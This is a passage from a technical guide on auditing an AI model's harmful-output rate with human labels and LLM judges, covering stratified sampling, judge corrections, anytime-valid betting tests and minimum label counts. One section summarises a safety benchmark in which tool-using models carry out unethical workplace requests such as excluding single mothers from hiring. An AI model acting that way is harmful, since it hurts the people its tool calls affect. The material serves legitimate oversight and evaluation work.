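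Both designs fix the total number of records in advance, so their efficiency gains are not evidence for or against optional stopping. The gains also don't carry over directly to a harmful-output rate, for which the best allocation may put most labels in the largest stratum, as it does in the invented pool.

One part of Shepherd's method, generalized raking, does suit estimating a rate. It adjusts the weights using information available for every record, including the error-prone version of the outcome. Suppose a simple random sample of 9,560 outputs from the invented pool contains 120 flagged ones. Each labelled output represents about 104.6 outputs in the pool, so the estimate is about 12,550 flagged outputs, but the auditor knows there are exactly 10,000. Generalized raking lowers the weight of each flagged output to about 83.3 and raises the weight of each of the others to about 104.9,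 so that the weighted totals of flagged and unflagged outputs match the pool. The auditor then uses these weights to estimate the harmful-output rate.

In general, many sets of weights could satisfy such constraints, so the method picks the set closest to the original weights. *Addressing errors in multiple variables using generalized raking and cumulative probability models* (2026) measures the distance between a new weight *a* and an original weight *b* as

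a × log(a/b) + b − a,

and minimises its sum over the validated records.

For the invented pool, raking on the judge's flags reduces the variance of a simple random sample by about 16%, as much as proportional allocation does. The benefit depends on how accurate the unvalidated data are. In an analysis of HIV data in *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators*, raking cut the variance by 92% to 97% for a coefficient relating immune-cell counts to death. For AIDS-related illness, which the unvalidated records captured much less accurately, the reduction was only 6% to 22%.

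## Using the judge to correct the estimate

Raking on the judge's flags is one of several ways to combine a cheap score for every output with human labels for a few. Another is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The auditor starts from the judge's average over the whole pool and corrects it for the judge's errors, measured on a random sample of outputs that reviewers have also labelled. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse a version in which the auditor also chooses how much weight, λ, to give the judge:

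estimate = λ × (judge's average over the pool) + average of (human label − λ × judge's score) over the labelled outputs.

The estimate is the share of harmful outputs in the sample when λ = 0 and the original method's estimate when λ = 1.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Across repeated random samples, the judge's mean score averages out to its mean over the whole pool, so the two terms with λ cancel on average and leave the average human label. A judge that flags outputs at random only adds noise. This requires a random sample and a λ that doesn't depend on the labels. Estimating λ from the same labels introduces a bias, which is small if there are enough labels.

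Suppose a random sample of 8,050 outputs from the invented pool contains 100 flagged outputs, about 20 more than expected. Reviewers find 24 harmful outputs in the sample, or 0.298%. The judge flagged 1.242% of the sample but 1% of the pool, so with λ = 0.2 the auditor subtracts 0.2 × 0.242, or 0.048 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 0.25%, almost exactly the true rate.

For *n* labels, with Y the human label and J the judge's score, the variance is

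variance = [Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, J) + λ² Var(J)] / n.

The judge's average over the pool adds nothing to this, because the judge has scored every output. The best weight is λ = Cov(Y, J)/Var(J), which gives

variance = Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's score and the human label. The share of labels saved is therefore ρ², the squared correlation. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimate based on a random sample and yes-or-no judge scores can do better.

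### Sixteen per cent against seventy-three

In the invented pool, the squared correlation between the judge's flag and harm is 0.16. Correcting the estimate with the flag therefore reduces the number of labels needed for an interval of plus or minus 0.1 percentage point by 16%, from 9,560 to about 8,050. The best weight for the flag is 0.2, the harmful share of flagged outputs minus the harmful share of unflagged outputs.

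Giving the judge full weight would more than triple the number of labels needed, to about 32,400. The judge is wrong about 8,495 outputs, while only 2,495 are harmful, so its errors vary more than harm does. In this pool, any weight above 0.4 is worse than ignoring the judge. An auditor who uses a software package for this method should check that it adjusts the weight.

Proportional allocation and raking also save 16% of the labels. All three methods leave uncertainty about which flags are right and how many harmful outputs the judge missed. About three-quarters of the remaining variance comes from the flagged outputs, but a random sample of 8,050 contains only about 80 of them. Neyman allocation labels 400 flagged outputs and needs 2,620 labels in total, a saving of 73%.

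The correction can't add to that saving if the judge gives only a yes or no. Every output in a stratum then has the same verdict, so the verdicts provide no further information for correcting the estimate.

### Why agreement is the wrong measure

For rare harm, the squared correlation is roughly the judge's sensitivity multiplied by its PPV, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Even if this judge caught every harmful output, a PPV of 20% would limit the saving in labels to about 20%. For the later model, which is ten times safer, the PPV falls to 2.4% and the correction would save only 2%. To save half the labels at the original harm rate, the judge would have to raise 1,200 false alarms instead of 8,000, without missing any more harmful outputs.

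The judge's overall agreement with reviewers shows almost none of this. The hypothetical judge agrees with them on 99.15% of outputs. A judge that flagged 0.25% of outputs at random would agree more often, on 99.5%, and give the correct average rate, but its flags would have no correlation with harm. Dorner and colleagues prove that such judges exist at every level of agreement from 50% to just below 100%.

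They also prove that if a judge with a yes-or-no score agrees with reviewers no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the reviewers' labels is at most 0.5. The correction then saves at most half the labels.

For rare harm, the same limit follows from counting the judge's errors. Success here means a harmless output, so the condition is that the judge makes at least as many errors as there are harmful outputs. Its errors are the harmful outputs it missed plus its false alarms, and the harmful outputs are those it missed plus those it caught. There are therefore at least as many false alarms as harmful outputs caught, so the PPV is at most 50%. Since sensitivity can't exceed 100%, sensitivity times PPV is also at most 50%.

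Dorner and colleagues had in mind new models that are more capable than their judges. In safety audits, the limit also applies to many good judges, because the model rarely fails. In the invented pool, a judge would have to be wrong about fewer than one output in 400 for the limit not to apply. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model has failures could save up to three-quarters of the labels.

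On a benchmark of multiple-choice questions and another of chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the judge's yes-or-no verdicts saved less than half the labels in every case but one, in which leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Probabilities from the judge helped more, but the limit of half still held for models about as good as the judge or better. The limit assumes uniform random sampling, so it doesn't apply to the 73% that Neyman allocation saves.

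Choi and colleagues tested an older correction that uses human labels only to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, then infers the true rate from the share of outputs the judge flags. On a multiple-choice test, this needed fewer labels than a simple random sample for only six of 56 model-judge pairs, and for none of 56 on a test that combines text and images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, yet the correction needed four times as many labels as estimating the rate without a judge.

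In the invented pool it would require about 49,000 labels, five times as many as a simple random sample. The judge flags 1% of outputs, and 80% of those are false alarms, so even a small error in the false-positive rate is large compared with the harmful-output rate.

### Letting the judge guide the labelling

A judge that gives each output a probability of harm can also help decide which outputs to label. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give every output its own labelling probability πᵢ, which is higher where the judge is less certain. They then estimate the rate as

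estimate = (1/N) × sum over the pool of [fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ].

N is the size of the pool, fᵢ is the judge's prediction for output *i*, and ξᵢ is 1 if reviewers label that output and 0 otherwise. An output with a labelling probability of 1 in 500 counts 500 times when drawn, which makes up for the 499 times out of 500 when it isn't drawn. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased for any judge, as long as every labelling probability is above zero. If all the probabilities are equal, the method reduces to prediction-powered inference with full weight on fᵢ.

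For a fixed pool, the variance is

variance = (1/N²) × sum over the pool of (Yᵢ − fᵢ)² × (1/πᵢ − 1).

Zrnic and Candès show that the best labelling probability is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error. If fᵢ is an accurate probability of harm *p*, this square root is √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of the label. The result is Neyman allocation with every output as its own stratum.

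They tested the method on a survey taken after the 2020 US election, using a model that predicted people's answers from their age, party and other characteristics. To estimate approval of Joe Biden's political messaging, the method needed over 85% fewer labels than a simple random sample without predictions, and about 25% fewer than uniform labelling with the correction. The correction alone must therefore have cut the number of labels by about 80%. Party and background evidently predict political approval far better than the invented judge's flag predicts harm.

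For yes-or-no outcomes, however, Zrnic and Candès use a simpler rule that makes the labelling probability proportional to the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Leaving out the square root matters a lot when harm is rare. If the invented judge gave accurate probabilities of 20% for flagged outputs and 0.05% for the rest, a flagged output would be 400 times as likely to be labelled as an unflagged one, whereas the best ratio is 18. About 80% of the labels would go to flagged outputs, and the audit would need 9,560 labels, exactly as many as a simple random sample. The rule also saves no labels in any other pool where the probabilities are accurate and all below one half.

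Zrnic and Candès largely fix this with a safeguard against overconfident judges, which mixes their rule with uniform labelling. Without it, a harmful output could get such a low score that its labelling probability is 1 in 10,000. Reviewers would probably never see it, but if they did, it would count as 10,000 harmful outputs and add one percentage point to the estimate. When labels arrive one at a time, the default is an equal mix. In the invented pool, an equal mix needs about 3,320 labels, and no single harmful output can add more than 0.06 percentage points.

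Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that giving each question its own labelling probability can fail. They had a smaller model answer each question ten times and based the probabilities on how much its answers varied in meaning, known as semantic entropy. This did no better than uniform sampling because the smaller model was sometimes confident about questions on which the evaluated model was not, and the resulting large weights dominated the estimate.

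The same signal did help when Liu and colleagues used it to form five strata. They allocated labels in proportion to each stratum's size times √(p(1 − p)) + 0.75, where *p* is the average share of the smaller model's answers that agreed with its most common one. On four benchmarks with known answers, this saved 15% to 28% of labels compared with uniform sampling, with an average of 22.9%. On one of them, the average error was nearly as low as with a perfect Neyman allocation.

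The added 0.75 prevents any stratum from being neglected, but the standard deviation of a yes-or-no label is at most 0.5, so the larger constant pulls the split towards proportional allocation. An auditor measuring rare harm would want a much smaller constant, as the invented pool shows.

| Use of the judge in the invented pool | Labels for ±0.1 point |
|---|---|
| None (simple random sample) | 9,560 |
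| Correction with full weight | 32,400 |
| Correction with the best weight | 8,050 |
| Labelling in proportion to the probability of harm | 9,560 |
| Equal mix of that rule and uniform labelling | 3,320 |
| Neyman allocation with 0.75 added to each standard deviation | 6,060 |
| Neyman allocation | 2,620 |

Finer judge scores could reduce the number of labels further. Suppose the scores identify 20,000 borderline outputs among the 990,000 unflagged ones, and these contain four-fifths of the harmful outputs that the judge missed. With three strata, Neyman allocation would need only about 1,060 labels. But about 620 of them would go to the 970,000 lowest-scoring outputs, and in 94% of audits none of the outputs labeled in that stratum would be harmful. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of almost 0.5% on the stratum's harmful-output rate, so an auditor who claimed a margin of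 0.1 points would be relying on the judge's scores for most of that precision.

All these label counts are for a budget fixed in advance. A later section covers labelling with unequal probabilities when the auditor can stop at any time.

### Planning the number of human reviews

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the variance formula into a planning rule. The auditor first works out n\*, the number of human reviews that the audit would need without a judge. If the judge scores N outputs, rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of reviews needed for the same precision:

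n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n\* − ρ²).

In Kim's example, an evaluation needs 200 reviews and the squared correlation is 0.7. With 2,000 judge scores, 65 reviews are enough. More judge scores bring diminishing returns, because *n* can never fall below n\*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

Kim warns that overestimating the correlation leads to too few reviews. If the squared correlation were really 0.16, those 65 reviews would give the same precision as about 77 reviews without the judge, instead of 200. The correlation is easy to overestimate when harm is rare. A random pilot of 400 outputs from the invented pool contains one harmful output on average, so the estimated correlation depends largely on whether the judge flagged it.

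Kim also calculates how much an auditor can reduce the number of reviews by assigning a larger share of them to outputs where the judge is less reliable. The reduction is up to 12.9% when the squared correlations in two strata are 0.8 and 0.1, but barely 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3. These gains are much smaller than in the invented pool because Kim gives both strata the same variance in human ratings.

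### Sharing reviewers among several tasks

An audit may need a separate estimate for each category of harm or each language, with one team of reviewers for all of them. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) study this problem with survey questions in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*. For each question, they calculate *A*, the variance that remains after the best judge correction. The ideal number of labels for a question is proportional to √(*wA*/*c*), where *w* is the question's importance and *c* is the cost of one label.

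Since A is unknown at first, their algorithm learns it during labelling. It adds a bonus to each question's estimate of A and then labels the question where one more label has the largest estimated gain for its cost. The bonus shrinks as a question gets more labels. It also helps when a pilot finds no harmful outputs in a category. With their settings, after 100 clean labels in one category and 2,000 labels in the whole audit, the bonus would be about 0.006. This is 12 times the true variance among the invented pool's unflagged outputs, so the category would continue to receive labels.

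In simulations with 100 questions, the algorithm needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an equal split across questions, with the same judge correction in both cases. On a real survey with 68 questions, where GPT-4.1-mini predicted each person's answers, it saved at most 4.5% compared with an equal split using the same predictions, and at most 6.9% compared with an equal split without them. The predictions helped little because the model gave everyone the same answer on 21 of the questions.

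### A correction in a safety benchmark

*Lumen-bench*, by Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), tests whether AI models with access to software tools carry out unethical workplace requests, such as excluding single mothers from a hiring process. It covers 30 models and five languages. In 16,822 responses, the model made a substantive tool call, meaning one that could change something and had meaningful inputs. OpenAI's o4-mini judged 94.8% of these responses harmful.

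One of the researchers, a native speaker of Portuguese, labelled 83 of the Portuguese responses without knowing which model had produced them.

| Judge's verdict | Responses | Human labels | Harmful by human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 14,499 | 24 | 21 |
| Refused or objected in words, but acted | 1,441 | 21 | 17 |
| Redirected | 685 | 25 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 197 | 13 | 2 |

Bonás and colleagues weighted the harmful share for each verdict by how often the judge gave that verdict, as in a stratified estimate. They estimated a harmful share of 82.5%, with a 95% interval from 69.4% to 92.9%, which excludes the judge's own figure. Across all completed trials, including those without such a tool call, the correction lowers the harmful rate from 8.2% to about 7.1%.

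Most of the correction comes from three responses that the judge had classed as compliant and the human reviewer had not. Each represents about 600 others, which explains the wide interval. The researchers spread the labels across the verdicts to check the judge on each one, which was inefficient for estimating the overall share. A simple random sample of 83 would have given a margin of about 8 percentage points instead of 12. Neyman allocation, with the rates known in hindsight, would have put 73 of the labels on "complied" responses and reduced the margin to about 7.

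Bonás and colleagues call the result a sensitivity estimate because it assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors in all five languages. They also compared o4-mini with judges from Anthropic and Google, and each pair agreed on whether a response was harmful 95% to 98% of the time. But all three judges could make the same mistakes, and no one labelled any Hindi or Mandarin responses to check. The estimate also depends on a single reviewer, whose errors it can't detect.

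## Combining unequal sampling with stopping at any time

Neyman allocation reduced the number of labels needed for the invented pool from 9,560 to 2,620, but only for an auditor who fixes the number in advance. Lai's band lets the auditor stop at any time but requires a simple random sample. The obvious way to combine unequal sampling with stopping at any time is to compute a band for each stratum, weight the bands by stratum size and add them. To keep the total probability of error at 5%, each of the two bands is allowed 2.5%.

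Suppose the auditor finds 80 harmful outputs among 400 flagged ones and none among 2,220 unflagged ones. The upper end of the band for the unflagged outputs is 0.51%, ten times their true rate and twice the rate of the whole pool. With the flagged outputs included, the upper end for the pool is 0.79%. Narrowing the combined interval to plus or minus 0.1 percentage point would take about 26,000 labels, ten times as many as with a fixed sample size.

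Lai's even spread of bets is only part of the problem. If the auditor wants to show that the rate is below 0.5% and places the best possible bet in each stratum, separate bounds would still take about 3,560 labels. The best bet on a simple random sample would take 3,870, so almost none of the saving from stratifying is left. Adding the bounds allows for both strata having rates at their upper bounds at once, and each bound is wider because it has only half of the error budget.

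The loss grows with the number of strata. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) calculates that with *J* equally large and equally variable strata, the combined interval is at least √J times as wide as one from a single pooled sample, so an auditor needs at least *J* times as many labels to match the pooled width. Using separate bands also changes the best split of labels. The auditor is now minimising a sum of widths, each proportional to Wσ/√n, so the best number of labels for a stratum is proportional to (Wσ)^(2/3). In the invented pool, about 24% of the labels would go to the flagged outputs, instead of the 15% under Neyman allocation.

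Separate bands are worth the extra labels if the audit report will give each stratum, such as each language, its own bound. They also let the auditor reweight the strata later if the mix of users changes. Other methods need fewer labels if the report will give only a single figure for the whole pool.

### One test across the strata

*Sequential stratified inference for the mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024) develops one such method for election audits. To apply it to the invented pool, the auditor considers every combination of stratum rates that would make the overall rate exactly 0.5%. For example, the flagged outputs could be 50% harmful and the others 0%, or 20% and 0.303%, or 0% and 0.505%. For each combination, a gambler bets against the stated rate in each stratum, and the auditor multiplies the gambler's wealth from the two strata. The auditor clears the pool once this product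 has reached 20 for every combination.

This test does not need to divide the 5%, because if the pool is at the limit, one of the combinations is the true one, and the wealth against it reaches 20 in at most 5% of audits. With the best bets and the best split, the test would clear the invented pool after about 2,070 labels, compared with 3,560 for separate bounds.

In simulated election audits, Spertus and colleagues found that their tests nearly always needed smaller samples than summed bounds, even though they gave the summed bounds the full error budget in every stratum. The exceptions were tests whose bets did not depend on which combination they were testing. Some simple versions can never clear certain pools, however many labels the auditor collects. One example is a test with a fixed stake and draws that alternate between two equal strata.

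Computation is the other drawback. With two strata, the program can divide the line of combinations into bands. In one set of simulations, going from 1 band to 100 cut the average sample size from 400, the maximum allowed, to 57, and the run with 100 bands took 20 seconds. More strata make the search harder, although Spertus and colleagues give a type of bet that keeps it manageable for any number of strata.

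### Betting on a corrected label

A different construction avoids the search over combinations and can use a separate judge score for each output. With it, the auditor turns each label into an estimate of the pool's rate and bets on that estimate.

Before each draw, the auditor has a judge's prediction for every output, meaning its probability of harm, and sets a labelling probability for every output. Let *r* be the output's chance of being drawn relative to its chance in a simple random sample, so that r = 2 means twice as likely. After drawing one output and getting its human label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the auditor calculates

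value = average prediction over the pool + (label − prediction) / r.

This is Zrnic and Candès's weighted estimate, calculated from a single label. It is extremely noisy, but still right on average for any judge. The auditor then updates the gambler's wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (limit − value)].

Here λ is the stake, unrelated to the weight on the judge in the previous section. If the true rate equals the limit, the value equals the limit on average, so the expected multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. If the true rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. In both cases, by Ville's inequality, the wealth reaches 20 in at most 5% of audits.

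In the invented pool, suppose the judge predicts 20% for flagged outputs and 0.05% for the rest, an average of 0.2495%. The auditor follows Neyman allocation and makes 15% of the draws from the flagged outputs, so r is 15.3 for flagged outputs and 0.86 for the others. With a limit of 0.5% and a stake of 0.7, there are four possible results.

| Output drawn | Value | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
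| Not flagged, harmless | 0.19% | 1.0022 |
| Not flagged, harmful | 117% | 0.18 |
| Flagged, harmless | −1.06% | 1.011 |
| Flagged, harmful | 5.5% | 0.965 |

Most draws are harmless unflagged outputs, and each raises the gambler's wealth by a fifth of a percent. A harmful output that the judge missed removes more than four-fifths of that wealth, and the gambler needs about 780 harmless unflagged outputs to recover. A harmful flagged output hardly changes the wealth, because the judge's flag already accounted for it.

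### Three conditions

The guarantee depends on how the auditor draws and bets, and the judge can be as wrong as it likes.

The auditor must fix the predictions, the labelling probabilities and the stake before each draw, using only earlier labels, but can change any of them between draws. The auditor can therefore retrain the judge or redefine the strata partway through the audit. Redefining the strata would invalidate separate bands for strata chosen in advance.

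Second, every output that could turn out more harmful than predicted must have some chance of being drawn. In practice this means nearly the whole pool. The auditor can skip only outputs counted as certainly harmful, since leaving them unread can make the estimate too high but not too low.

Third, the wealth must never become negative, whatever the label. In the example, the worst result is a harmful unflagged output, whose value of 117% limits the stake to 1/(1.17 − 0.005), or about 0.86. This condition determines which outputs the auditor should label.

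### Results from evaluations and audits

*CELEUS* applies this construction to sampling outputs without replacement. It uses the known labels, predicts the rest with a small model, and corrects the predictions with each new label. Each remaining item's chance of being drawn is at least 0.4 times what it would be under uniform sampling. On three benchmarks, it needed 3,156 to 5,840 evaluated items for an interval 5 percentage points wide, compared with 6,889 to 15,336 for a standard betting method, which is the reduction of 54% to 62% mentioned earlier.

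However, a version with uniform sampling and no predictions already saved 37% to 46% of the labels, just by building the intervals differently. Adding predictions and unequal sampling together cut the remaining labels by a further 18% to 37%. On the news-classification benchmark, unequal sampling reduced the variance of the individual estimates by only 5%.

*CELEUS* widens its interval to allow for the pool being only a sample. For the smallest of the three pools, with 68,221 items, this adds about 0.57 percentage points to each side, and labelling more of the pool doesn't reduce it. An auditor whose claim concerns only the pool can leave this allowance out.

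The same paper criticises an earlier method, Cer-Eval, for adjusting its groups of similar items as results come in, when its guarantee covers only groups fixed in advance. In a synthetic test designed to expose the problem, Cer-Eval's nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time at stopping, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*. An auditor who splits a stratum because its first labels looked alarming makes the same mistake, unless the correction uses the actual probability of each draw.

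*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving, in an audit of 33,403 wildlife species labels from Kenya. The team stratified the labels by species and camera station, mixed Neyman allocation with proportional sampling, and applied a betting method to the corrected labels. Estimating the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points took a median of 603 expert reviews. A method that compares prior and posterior, as Lai's band does, took 4,021 on a simple random sample, and an ordinary interval with a fixed sample size would have taken 1,481. But the mistakes were strongly clustered at particular cameras, and the 1,481 figure implies that nearly a fifth of the labels were wrong. An audit has much less to learn from when only one output in several hundred is harmful.

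*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers items that arrive one at a time, such as live conversations. For each item, a program uses the scores of several judges to set the probability of requesting a human label, then selects at random. This probability is proportional to the label's standard deviation, estimated from earlier labels, and has a fixed minimum. The program also estimates how much weight to give each judge's score.

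In simulations with three judges and 10,000 items, half of them positive, their method needed 620 human labels on average to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide. The anytime-valid version of Zrnic and Candès's method needed 734, and uniform labelling with a judge correction needed 880. On Chatbot Arena, a dataset of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, their method needed about 870 labels, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative.

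Gao and colleagues also tested which part of the method mattered. Choosing items by the learned standard deviation saved only about 10% compared with choosing them uniformly. Choosing items on which the judges were undecided did no better than uniform sampling, and choosing items on which the judges disagreed with each other did much worse. The intervals still contained the true rate as often as they should when all three judges were biased, or when a shared fault reversed part of their signal on 8% of the items. The finding about disagreement is the most useful for an auditor, because sending disputed outputs to human reviewers seems natural.

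### Small labelling probabilities force small stakes

The third condition explains much of why uniform sampling does surprisingly well in several of these comparisons. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) estimates a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, using earlier models' results to predict which questions the new model will get right. If one question has a very small chance of being drawn, dividing by that chance could produce an enormous value. The stake has to be small enough to allow for that value, even if it never occurs. If the question's chance of being drawn is one-hundredth of the uniform probability, the stake can't exceed about 0.01.

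One rule chooses questions to make the gambler's wealth grow quickly at both ends of the current interval. With 500 questions, this rule did much worse than uniform sampling when combined with betting, even when the program was given the true probability of a correct answer to every question. A likelihood ratio, tested in place of the bet on corrected values, was affected less by small labelling probabilities but more by poor predictions.

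Hsu and Shekhar found that no rule for choosing questions was best in all of their simulated settings, but betting with uniform sampling was competitive in every one. They suggest that uniform sampling is good enough when the model is likely to answer most questions correctly. That is the setting closest to an audit for rare harm.

### Why minimum variance is the wrong aim

Zhou and colleagues derive the best labelling probabilities for a test that can stop at any time. The wealth has to reach a threshold of 1/α, so the number of draws is roughly log(1/α) divided by the growth rate, which is the average increase in log wealth per draw. The best probabilities are therefore those that maximise the growth rate. Neyman allocation instead minimises the variance of the estimate, which is equivalent only when the stake is small enough for the third condition not to matter.

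Their method, SOLD, compares two versions of a model on a pool of prompts. The outcome for a prompt is 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old version is, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the auditor wants to show that the new version is better, and consider two prompts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's probability of 1, 0 and −1 | 99%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 40%, 20%, 40% |
| Judge's prediction | 0.985 | 0 |
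| Standard deviation | 0.157 | 0.894 |
| Furthest the outcome could fall below the prediction | 1.985 | 1 |
| That distance divided by the standard deviation | 12.6 | 1.1 |

Neyman allocation labels prompt A about a sixth as often as prompt B because the judge's prediction for A is nearly certain. But if that prediction is wrong, the outcome could be almost 2 below it, and the small labelling probability would magnify this further. A therefore restricts the stake about eleven times as much as B (last row), even though the judge's probability for the bad outcome is only one in 200. As the judge's confidence about such prompts increases, the stake has to shrink, and the growth rate under Neyman allocation can fall towards zero.

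SOLD prevents this by setting a minimum labelling probability for each prompt. The minimum is proportional to the prompt's downside, the furthest its outcome could fall below the prediction, and it rises with the stake. SOLD distributes the probability above these minimums so that a small increase would raise the growth rate equally for every prompt. Zhou and colleagues prove that as the permitted error shrinks to zero, no betting test based on these corrected values needs fewer draws on average than SOLD.

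SOLD recalculates the best design after each new label and mixes it with a little uniform sampling, in case the judge is confidently wrong. The comparison methods used the same betting method and stopping rule. They differed from SOLD only in which prompts they labelled, except that uniform labelling without a judge also left the judge's predictions out of the estimate. The table gives each method's average number of labels relative to SOLD's.

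| Labelling design | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform, with judge correction | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Equal mix of Neyman and uniform | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| Uniform, without a judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |

The simulations used pools of 3,000 prompts and judges with accuracies from 84.1% to 99.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge for four updates of older models such as Llama 2. Neyman allocation became worse as the judge improved. In the hardest simulated case, it needed 1,426 labels with a 93.3% accurate judge and 2,743 with a 99.9% accurate judge, while SOLD needed 518 with the 99.9% accurate judge.

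The gap between SOLD and uniform labelling with a judge correction is much smaller. On these tests, an auditor who skipped the optimisation would have needed 16% to 36% more labels. SOLD's efficiency also depends on how well calibrated the judge's probabilities are. When the judge was strongly overconfident, SOLD needed almost twice as many labels as a version that recalibrates the judge during the audit. SOLD's error guarantee still held, and wrong decisions were extremely rare for every method.

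### Outputs the judge calls safe

All of these tests concern accuracy, where both right and wrong answers are common. To apply the floor to rare harm, the auditor has to reverse its direction. Clearing a pool means showing that the harm rate is low, so the risk is that an output is more harmful than predicted. The downside of an output is therefore 1 minus the judge's predicted probability of harm. It is 0.8 for a flagged output with a prediction of 20%, and 0.9999 for an output with a prediction of 0.01%. The floor is highest for the outputs that the judge rates as almost certainly safe, which make up nearly the entire pool.

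The next table gives the approximate number of labels needed to show that the harmful-output rate in the invented pool is below 0.5%. It compares a judge that only flags outputs with the previous section's finer scores, which also pick out 20,000 borderline outputs. Each figure is log(20) divided by the growth rate. The figures assume that the predictions are right for each group and that the auditor knows the best stake, so a real audit would need more labels.

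| Labelling design | Flags only | Finer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, no judge | 3,870 | 3,870 |
| Uniform, with judge correction | 3,160 | 3,140 |
| Neyman allocation | 2,210 | 2,290 |
| Equal mix of Neyman and uniform | 2,080 | 1,770 |
| Fastest growth | 2,070 | 1,650 |

With flags only, Neyman allocation is close to the best design because it already sends 85% of the labels to unflagged outputs. Finer scores cut its fixed-size label count from 2,620 to 1,060 but make it slightly worse for sequential stopping. It then sends only 59% of the labels to the 970,000 lowest-scoring outputs, which forces a smaller stake. The fastest design sends 88% of the labels to those outputs and has a stake of about 0.86. At that stake, the floor alone requires the auditor to spread about 86% of the draws almost evenly over the pool, leaving only about one in seven to allocate using the judge's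 scores.

Uniform labelling rarely draws the flagged outputs, so it does worse here than in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, with a figure almost twice the best. The equal mix comes within 7% of the best design and is much easier to explain in an audit report. It also gives every output at least half the labelling probability it would have under uniform labelling.

Without such a minimum, undersampling one group can greatly increase the number of labels an audit needs. Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound on the growth rate that depends on how rarely the least-sampled outputs are drawn. If the auditor labels any group of apparently safe outputs at one-hundredth of the uniform rate, showing that the pool is below the 0.5% limit would take about 120,000 labels, even if the group contains no harmful outputs. Skipping the group would break the second condition. Even with a judge that never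 made a mistake, the auditor would need about 1,190 labels to prove that the pool is below the limit, for reasons the next section explains.

Showing that a pool fails takes far fewer labels than showing that it passes. The auditor now has to guard against outputs that are less harmful than predicted. An output with a prediction of zero can't be, so it needs no label. The auditor can set the prediction to zero for every unflagged output and sample only from the flagged ones. The invented pool is above a limit of 0.1% if more than 10% of its flagged outputs are harmful. If the true share is 20%, showing this takes about 70 labels on average, compared with about 3,800 from a simple random sample. An auditor who suspects that a model is unsafe can therefore start with the flagged outputs and move on to the rest of the pool only if that test is inconclusive.

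## Very rare harms: how many labels no method can avoid

Even if the judge were perfect, the auditor of the invented pool would need to collect about 1,190 labels, because the auditor doesn't know the judge is perfect and has to rule out harm among the outputs it passed. A short argument shows that every method has a labeling requirement of this kind.

### The 3/d limit

Take a pool with no harmful outputs and an audit that clears it after *n* labels. The audit may use any judge, any allocation and any rule for choosing the next output. Now pick a share *d* of the outputs at random and suppose that they are harmful after all, while the judge's scores stay the same. Unless one of the *n* labels lands on a changed output, the auditor sees the same clean labels, makes the same choices and clears the pool. Each label avoids the changed outputs with a probability of about 1 − d, so the audit misses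 all of them with probability

(1 − d)ⁿ, approximately.

This is an average over all possible placements of the harm, so for at least one placement the chance of false clearance is at least as high. To keep that chance to at most 5% wherever the harm is, the auditor needs (1 − d)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes about 3/d labels.

The rule of three gave this same number as the labels needed from a random sample with no harmful outputs. It is also the minimum for any method, so on a pool free of harm, no allocation or judge can need fewer labels than simple random sampling. Varying the stopping point doesn't lower the minimum, which also applies to the average number of labels. An auditor who accepts failing to clear a harmless pool half the time could manage with 2.3/d labels.

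For a limit of 0.01%, the minimum is nearly 30,000 labels, or about 2,500 hours at five minutes each. For a limit of ten outputs in a million, it is about 259,000 labels, a little less than 3/d because that many labels cover a large part of the pool.

If the pool's true rate is *p*, the labels only have to rule out a further d − p of hidden harm, so the minimum becomes about 3/(d − p). For the invented pool, the minimum is 1,190 labels at a limit of 0.5%, compared with 1,650 for the best design in the previous section and 3,870 for a simple random sample. At a limit of 0.3%, the minimum rises to about 5,920.

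### Two published versions

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study the same problem in tasks such as legal discovery, where a search selects documents for lawyers and nobody reads the rest. They prove that an audit has to label on the order of N₀/m of the N₀ unselected documents to rule out *m* missed ones, even if the audit is adaptive and lawyers have read every selected document. In the invented pool, ruling out 1,000 missed harmful outputs among the 990,000 unflagged ones takes about 2,970 labels.

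They also prove that labels on selected documents alone give no information about the relevant documents the search missed, since those labels would be the same if every unselected document were relevant. Their results assume that reviewers make no mistakes and that the search is fixed before the audit. An auditor who uses the missed outputs to improve the judge therefore needs fresh labels to certify the new version.

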